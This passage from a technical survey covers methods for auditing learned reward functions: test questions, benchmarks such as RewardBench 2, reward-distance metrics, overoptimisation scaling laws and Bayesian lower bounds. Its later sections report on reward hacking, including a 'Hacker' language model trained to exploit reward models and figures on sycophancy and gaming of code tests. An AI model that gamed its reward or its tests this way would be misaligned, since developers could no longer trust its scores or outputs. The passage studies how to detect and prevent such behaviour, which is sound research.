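The exact test also requires the human's reward, and anyone who could write that down could train the robot on it instead. Brown and colleagues therefore built approximate tests from people's comparisons. In a driving simulation with artificial raters, the best tests made no mistakes, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's comparisons, a test was right 72 percent of the time, which is far too unreliable for certification.

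The assumption that the tester and the robot share features is also hard to meet. The features can come from a neural network, so the mathematics applies to the last layer of a language reward model, which is linear. But the tester would have to express the right reward in terms of that network's several thousand internal numbers, and nobody knows how to do that for human values in general. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover every environment with the same states and reward, but only if the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it.

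### Testing the explanation as well as the score

A reward can give the right score for the wrong reason. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own, so a reward for stopping only for people fits the data as well as a reward for stopping for people or dogs.

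The tester picks a situation from the data, such as a person crossing the road with a dog, and asks the program to explain the reward for that situation. The program returns the reward and the influence of each feature. If the weight on "dog" is low, the tester learns that the car might not stop for a dog alone, even if they had never thought of that case. If the explanation doesn't match the right reasoning, the program offers another from a different reward function that also fits the data. The tester says which of the two is closer, and the program uses the answer to update its estimate of the reward function.

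If a reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient (the rate at which the reward changes with each feature) is the list of weights, so one correct gradient from the tester determines the whole reward. Saliency maps in this method show only the size of each weight, not its sign, so with three features up to eight rewards could produce the same map. Choosing between two explanations provides less information than writing the correct one, but if the explanations are random, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, and ten choices would eliminate about 99.9 percent of them.

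Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simple simulated environments that differed from the training data. The table shows the average true reward that policies earned after training on each learned reward.

| Environment | No explanations | Choices between gradients | Choices between saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for dogs and people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
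| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Planning a route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients helped in every environment. With saliency maps, the program learned that dogs mattered but not whether stopping for them was good or bad, and the resulting policy did much worse than one trained without explanations. Adding more of the original data did not solve the problem, because the extra rollouts added no information about the missing cases. Accuracy on new situations stopped improving after 128 ranked rollouts for the weighted sums and 1,024 for the neural networks.

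Mahmud and colleagues report no experiment with human testers, so their results show what correct feedback can achieve but not how well people would provide it. The method also requires features that a tester can recognise. In a neural network, a feature's influence may change between situations, so an explanation of a familiar case could fail to reveal a fault in a new one.

### Benchmarks for language reward models

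Developers of language models test rewards on a much larger scale. *RewardBench* (2024) established the usual format, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer and the score is the percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. RM-Bench, from the same year, added pairs that test whether a model misses small errors or prefers a worse answer because its style is polished. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) says RewardBench rarely exposes these two faults.

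*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by giving most prompts one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50 to 25 percent. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. New prompts matter because old ones may already be in a reward model's training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the developers of Skywork, a family of reward models, removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

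The benchmark needs a defensible right answer for every prompt, and the method for finding one depends on the subject. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks whether each answer complies. For factual questions, two language models judge each answer independently, and the researchers keep it only if the two agree. For mathematics, the researchers take the answer that most attempts reach and then check every case by hand. The "focus" category compares a normal answer with three that respond to a slightly altered question.

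Another category, "ties", covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the right answers. Suppose a model gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "pink" 1. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but "green" is only 1 point above "pink" and 3 points below "red". A policy trained on these scores would gain more from changing "green" to "red" than from correcting "pink" to "green".

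The overall score is the average of the six category scores. The table shows results from the 2025 paper for two specialised models and two general-purpose language models used as judges.

| Model | Overall | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Facts | Ties | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 |
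| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 |

Skywork-V2 had the highest overall score of the models tested, but it chose the wrong answer for about a third of the precise instructions. Category scores are therefore more useful than the overall score for deciding whether a reward suits a particular purpose.

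Reward models have since come close to the maximum on some older tests. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 67.6 overall on RM-Bench but 42.1 on the benchmark's hardest pairs, below the 50 expected from guessing. The best Skywork-V2 model, trained on 40 million comparisons, scored 96.0 overall and 93.5 on the hardest pairs.

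Newer benchmarks show that much remains difficult. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adjust to users with different preferences, and the best of 24 models chose correctly in only 49 percent of cases. Other benchmarks cover legal answers (*LegalRewardBench*, 2026), long research reports (*DeepResearch RewardBench*, 2026) and rewards for robots. When language models act as judges in *LegalRewardBench*, they see each pair of answers in both orders, because the order may affect their choice.

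### Faults that nobody thought to test

All these tests can miss faults that their designers did not anticipate. Christian and colleagues found one such fault, a low score for "homosexuals", when they had reward models score every one-token answer. Similar scores can also hide differences between reward models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained two reward models for images and text that scored 59.7 and 60.3 percent on one benchmark. On another, the first scored higher on reasoning (63.4 to 56.8 percent) and the second on spotting invented details (78.4 to 72.0 percent).

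People do not have to invent every test case. Brown and colleagues' program derives its questions from the desired reward, and under the right conditions those questions detect every fault. Mahmud and colleagues' explanations can expose a mistake about lone dogs even if no tester has thought of such dogs. With both methods, people need to know the relevant features instead of foreseeing each case, which is realistic for some robots but much less so for a model that scores essays or medical advice.

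A test also remains useful after someone discovers a fault. Developers can run it on every later model, as they now do with RM-Bench's pairs on style. This protects against known faults, although developers may end up training models to pass the test. Malik and colleagues suspect this happened with the first RewardBench, because scores on the old and new versions agreed less closely for outside developers' models than for models Malik's team had trained.

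A failed test is also much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single pair in the wrong order proves that a reward has a fault, though not how serious it is. Many faults are not hard to anticipate. Seven published driving rewards failed a test that required only adding up the points for a crash and for a parked car and comparing the totals.

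## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A test case checks a reward in one situation. An auditor who also has a trusted reward function, such as the score built into a simulator, can compare the learned reward with it over thousands of steps and express the disagreement as one number. This comparison requires no policy training, so it is fast, and a bad result cannot be caused by the training algorithm. It can also reveal differences that no policy would show in the original environment. For example, Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. Both have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but only one makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile if the agent sometimes slips.

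A useful distance between two reward functions has to remove the differences that do not matter before comparing them, and researchers disagree about which ones those are. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because shaping can make equivalent rewards look far apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two rewards can also be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

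### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, removes potential shaping and scale. It first puts each reward into a canonical form, a standard version shared by all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of one step. The capital letters are random states and actions, and E is the average over them. The three added terms use the average reward for leaving s′, for leaving s, and over all steps.

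Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Applying the formula to that addition alone shows that it cancels:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + E[γ(γΦ(S′) − Φ(s′)) − (γΦ(S′) − Φ(s)) − γ(γΦ(S′) − Φ(S))] = γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)] = 0

The final difference is zero because S and S′ have the same distribution.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

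distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward changes nothing. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1.

The corridor from the first section has three states, A, B and G, and γ = 0.9. The table lists all nine steps between them, with the true reward, the misleading shaped reward and the canonical form. All nine steps count equally.

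| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | −0.23 |
| A to G | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 | −0.23 |
| B to B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.23 |
| B to G | 1 | −4 | 0.47 |
| G to A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| G to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| G to G | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

For the step from A to B, the true reward gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.33 − 0.33 − 0.9 × 0.22 = −0.23. The shaped reward gives 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3.17) − 1.83 − 0.9 × 0.06 = −0.23. The distance between the two rewards is therefore 0.

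A faulty reward that gives 1 for entering B instead of G has a distance of 0.72 from the true reward. If the rewards were not first put in canonical form, the harmless shaped reward and the faulty one would both have a Pearson distance of 0.80 from the true reward.

A simpler method is to correlate the returns of complete rollouts, but shaping distorts those returns when rollouts start in different states. In a task where an agent moves along a line, this method gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, while EPIC gave them less than 0.001. A rough EPIC estimate for that task took 17 seconds to compute.

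### From distance to regret

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one, the return lost by following the best policy for R̂ is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward's values. K is large if the optimal policies often take steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound applies to any environment with the same states and actions, including ones that the auditor has never seen, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps that the policies take there.

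The bound on regret is loose. In the corridor, K is at least 9, because the best policy always steps from A to B at the start and that step makes up one ninth of the sample. The bound is then more than 600 times the distance. No policy's regret can exceed 0.9 there, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.0015.

The researchers' experiments were more encouraging. In PointMaze, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned four rewards from synthetic data and measured each one's distance from the true reward. They also trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

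| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixed steps | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from step-by-step labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
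| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones. Rollouts from the policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards would not have revealed the problem, because those policies earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. But four rewards in two widely separated groups are weak evidence that distance predicts finer differences, and of the two good rewards, the one with the larger distance led to the better policy in the new maze.

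Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near a remote spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert policies rarely or never go there, so the distance measured on either policy's rollouts was almost zero, even though a policy trained on Mirage failed. Mixing the two kinds of rollout gave a larger distance. They therefore recommend a coverage distribution that includes as many plausible steps as possible.

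More recent evidence is less favourable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured EPIC distances for reward programs that language models had written and revised over five rounds. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the programs were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the simulator's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. However, the distance was almost unrelated to how well the trained policies scored, with rank correlations of −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks.

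This does not contradict the bound, which concerns policies that fully optimise their reward. Training was short, and shaping, which EPIC ignores by design, can make a reward much easier to learn from. The study also sampled steps from competent policies, which gives the kind of narrow coverage that Mirage exploits. Still, engineers choosing among reasonable candidates with limited training face much the same conditions, and EPIC did not help on average under those conditions.

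### Steps that cannot happen

Five of the nine steps in the corridor table can never occur. The robot cannot jump from A to G, return from B to A, or do anything after the episode ends at G. EPIC still uses the rewards for these steps because its canonical form averages over all pairs of states. The distance therefore stays valid if the environment changes, but a learned reward may give arbitrary values for steps unlike those in its training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

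Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. The last term can still pair two states that do not follow each other, but they are close together. Shaping still cancels, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

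Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, which uses a simulated arm. The table shows distances from the true reward, measured on random steps, and the true returns of the trained policies.

| Environment | Reward learned from | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Step-by-step labels | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 |
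| Bouncing Balls | Comparisons | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Step-by-step labels | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Comparisons | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rated two successful rewards as no better than unrelated ones. When the researchers also trained the first reward on impossible steps, its EPIC distance fell to 0.01, which confirms that those steps had caused the high distance. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but their distances differed by only about 0.01 even though the second reward led to a 60 percent lower return, so the size of the difference was a poor guide to how much worse the second reward was.

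DARD assumes that the transition model is accurate and that the environment will behave the same way after deployment. Transition models learned from data worked nearly as well as exact ones in these two simple environments. DARD works poorly when neighbouring steps have similar rewards, as in PointMaze, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison.

### Soundness and completeness

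Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, asked what a distance should guarantee. Suppose someone switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly, so that J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). The loss under the true reward R₁ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). A distance d is sound if, for some fixed number U, every such switch satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

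It is complete if, for some fixed number L above zero, there is always at least one such switch with

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

With a sound distance, a small value is enough to guarantee low regret. With a complete one, low regret also guarantees a small value, so the distance never raises a serious alarm about a harmless difference. (Completeness has a further condition for rewards under which all policies are equally good.)

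Skalse and colleagues proved that no EPIC-like distance, meaning one that removes only shaping and scale, is sound. Their proof hides two opposite rewards behind a large shared component that has no effect in the environment. In the corridor, suppose we add 1,000 to both the true reward and its negative for jumping from A to G. The robot can never make that jump, so one reward still favours reaching the goal and the other still favours avoiding it. But the 1,000 dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.0009. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because it is proportional to the size of the reward's values, which the 1,000 inflates. Skalse and colleagues object that a loss should be judged relative to how much policies can gain or lose.

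EPIC is not complete either. Suppose one reward function gives 1 if a certain action leads to one state and 0.1 if it leads to another, a second swaps these values, and both give 0 otherwise. The action's expected reward is positive under both, whatever the transition probabilities, so they rank all policies identically, but the EPIC distance between them is positive. DARD can also assign a positive distance to reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for it.

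Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics are a family of distances that are both sound and complete. They remove shaping, scale and any change that leaves the average reward for each action in each state the same. One way to do this uses the values of a fixed policy π, which can be as simple as acting at random:

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the return that π earns from state s under the reward R, and the average is over the states that the action can lead to. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping cancels. If π always advances in the corridor, V(B) = 1 under the true reward, and staying at B gets 0 − 1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. Under the shaped reward, V(B) = −4, and staying gets −0.5 + 4 + 0.9 × (−4) = −0.1. All four possible steps get the same values as in Jenner and Gleave's simplification, and the impossible jump has no effect. The method then divides each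 reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

A STARC distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that any other sound and complete distance agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Intermediate distances are harder to interpret. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of rewards are roughly unrelated, so an arbitrary reward would get a mid-range value.

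The team compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that measured size and distance in the same way. This advantage is consistent but modest, and random rewards may not resemble learned ones. The way of measuring size and distance also matters, since one unusual choice reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form from 0.778 to 0.052.

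The guarantees assume a finite number of states and an exact calculation. Reacher has continuous positions and speeds, so the team had to estimate the distances from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 might have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one.

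The dispute over EPIC is partly about which environment matters. If someone later builds a shortcut from A to G, the robot will take it under either reward in the counterexample, so the small EPIC distance between the two rewards is correct for that environment. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating STARC for the environment where the policy will run. This requires the ability to sample from that environment, but not a written model of it.

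### Small samples

Auditors often have only recorded steps and their rewards. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different steps. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that the usual way of estimating EPIC's averages becomes unreliable when most pairs are missing. They applied random shaping 1,000 times to a constant reward with eight states. With complete data, the canonical value of one step was the same every time. With about a third of the steps missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with about 77 percent missing it was 7.36.

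Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over the steps that are likely to be in the data. This leaves some shaping in place, because the states that follow s, those that follow s′ and those in the data as a whole have different average potentials. EPIC avoids this problem by using the same distribution for S and S′. SRRD cancels the remaining shaping by adding four more averages, over steps leading out of these groups of states.

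Nyanhongo and colleagues proved upper limits on the error that missing steps can cause. The limits are M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The proof assumes that both rewards cover the same steps and that few of the moves the environment naturally produces are missing. A lower limit does not guarantee that a method will have a smaller error in every case.

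In 20 × 20 grids, SRRD needed less data than the other two distances to identify equivalent rewards. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did barely better than comparing rewards without first converting them to a canonical form. Another experiment used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, in settings including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 combinations of setting and type of reward, often by only a few percentage points. Both experiments tested whether SRRD can identify rewards with a common origin, which is easier than predicting how a policy trained on them will behave.

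Nyanhongo and colleagues also criticise STARC for the amount of computation it needs. Estimating V in a large environment means training a neural network, which partly defeats the purpose of avoiding policy training. However, the policy stays fixed, so this training doesn't involve searching for better behaviour.

### When there is no trusted reward

All these distances need a true reward to compare the learned one with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data sets that include the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. When engineers have to learn a reward, the true one is usually missing, which also limited Brown and colleagues' exact test. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares rankings of rollouts instead, to avoid resource-intensive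 policy training, but this also requires a true reward.

The distances are therefore most useful for testing reward-learning methods on tasks with known answers. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) used EPIC this way to test reward models that score a camera image by how well it matches a written goal. They fine-tuned the models to reflect simple facts about each task, for example that a pole leaning left is as good as one leaning equally far right. The EPIC distance from the simulator's reward fell from 0.43 to 0.28 for balancing a pole, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 for reaching with a robot arm. Such results support the learning method, but they do not show that a reward it produces for a new task is correct.

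If the true reward exists but takes a lot of work to query, as when experts have to score each step, engineers can build a substitute that is easier to query and compare the learned reward with that. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is 0.10 from the substitute, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

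By the same inequality, if two training runs produce rewards 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true reward, even when nobody knows the true reward. Engineers can also set aside candidate rewards before training if they are nearly equivalent to one already tried, as Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest.

Agreement between learned rewards is weaker evidence that they are correct. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, arguing that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. Kalra and Brown trained a decision tree and a neural network on the same biased CartPole data, and both ignored the cart's position, so their agreement on that point would have been falsely reassuring.

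## Optimising against a reward to find its faults

Recorded rollouts may never include the situations where a reward's fault matters, but a policy in training often reaches them. It tries far more behaviour than any auditor could list and repeats whatever scores well, including behaviour nobody foresaw. Supporters of this approach conclude that engineers should train a policy on the reward before deployment and examine what it does. For example, researchers found the fault in the neural network reward for Beam Rider only when they trained policies on that reward. This method also needs no trusted reward for comparison, although someone still has to judge the resulting behaviour.

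### Choosing the best of many samples

The mildest form of search, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the tester keeps the highest-scoring one. People can then judge whether the selected answers get better or worse as n grows.

Best-of-n sampling finds rarer faults as n increases. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a defect that makes the reward model score it above everything else. The best of 10 answers will have the defect about 1 percent of the time, the best of 1,000 about 63 percent, and the best of 5,000 more than 99 percent. A static test with 300 ordinary answers would probably contain no answer with the defect.

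Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by the KL divergence, which is zero if selection leaves the mix of answers unchanged and grows as the selected answers become less typical of the original model. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), for best-of-n sampling it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each extra unit of pressure takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so searching harder with best-of-n soon becomes impractical.

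### Trial policies and fresh policies

Training can go further because each update builds on behaviour that earlier updates pushed towards a high score. The tester trains a trial policy on the learned reward, usually in simulation, and inspects its rollouts.

McKinney and colleagues recommend a relearning test, in which the tester freezes the finished reward and trains a new policy on it from random initial weights. The policy that trained while the reward was being learned is a poor substitute, because new comparisons kept correcting the reward for that policy's behaviour at the time. The new policy performs poorly at first and may reach states that the old one never visited.

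They ran this test in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training made the original policies better but the new ones worse. In the 8-million-step data, most of the compared clips showed good running, so the researchers suspect the reward gave little guidance on how to get from bad running to good.

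Another experiment used a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely entered the outer room, and a single reward network could give wrongly high values there. With one network, some new policies did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

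These tasks are simple, and the effect of longer training did not clearly appear in the gridworlds. A later experiment shows that the amount of training in the test also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on rewards that its method had corrected. The corrected rewards generally still worked, and in a pandemic simulation longer training improved the result. But in a glucose-monitoring task, the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They advise using the same number of steps for the repair and the later training.

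### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as answers are optimised harder against a learned reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

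With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score's gain:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 by n = 60,000.

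Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fit up to n = 60,000. The results of a mild search can therefore help forecast those of a stronger search of the same kind. Forecasting across methods is harder, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller reward model, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score.

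If the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal spread, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward, so true reward rises more slowly than the score but never drops. The fall in true reward therefore means that the errors have some other pattern, such as growing larger among unusual answers.

### How much pressure the data can support

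Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far engineers can safely optimise a reward learned from M comparisons. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. Even perfect knowledge of those answers would only let a policy choose the best of them, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

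The researchers conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM), because optimising harder than that risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about ten times as many samples. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, drawing up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from an unchanged model, and the researchers left tests with human preferences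 and trained policies for later work.

### Bounds under many plausible rewards

These curves require a gold reward, which engineers rarely have. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, evaluate a policy without one. Their method, Bayesian REX, keeps many rewards that fit the data instead of choosing one:

1. Train a network to convert each video frame into 64 features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them.
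2. Rank 12 demonstrations, which gives 66 comparisons.
3. Propose random changes to the weights and accept them more often if they fit the comparisons better. This produces a large collection of weight lists in which the more plausible ones appear more often.
4. Run the policy and record its average total for each feature. Multiplying these totals by each weight list gives the policy's return under each plausible reward.
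5. Sort the returns and take the 5th percentile as a lower bound.

Generating 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop. The table shows the results for two Atari games. The "partly trained" policy is the best of four that the researchers saved while training on the true reward, and the "idle" policy never acts in Beam Rider and never releases the ball in Breakout.

| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
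|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most plausible reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy had the highest average because it survived for almost 100,000 steps and many plausible rewards gave a small amount for each step, but the lower bound flagged it. In Breakout, the same bound wrongly flagged the best policy, because the best demonstration had scored only 32 and the data didn't show whether hitting the upper bricks was good.

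A low bound therefore shows that the data are not enough to tell whether a policy is good. Brown and colleagues added one rollout from the idle policy, ranked below the demonstrations, and one from the best policy, ranked above them. The best policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. This method works well with a trial policy, because training finds the unfamiliar behaviour and the bound indicates which rollouts people should judge. It still requires features that can express the right reward.

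### Training one model to exploit and another to detect

An ordinary trial policy finds exploits only in passing. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a language model called the Hacker to look for them. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's training maximises

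reward score + 0.5 × log A

with a penalty for straying too far from normal text. An answer with A = 0.9 loses only 0.05 points, while one with A = 0.1 loses 1.15. The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred and from suspicious Hacker answers, mainly those that score above the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction inside the network.

The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward score multiplied by A² or A³. With A², an answer keeps 81 percent of its score if A is 0.9 and 4 percent if A is 0.2. The table shows results for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

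| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Original reward | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Original reward with the Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

The Auditor also distinguished genuine answers from exploits that received similar reward scores. Across 500 of each, the average reward score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21.

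The Auditor was less reliable on unfamiliar faults. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it ranks a genuine answer above an exploit, where guessing gives 0.5. Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 on the kind of exploit they were trained on. Those trained on sycophancy or length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on each other's exploits, but scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when Auditors were trained on either of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse. Because the researchers chose all three faults in advance, the experiment gives little evidence of how the system would handle a fault that nobody had named. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's internal activity.

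### Planting known faults

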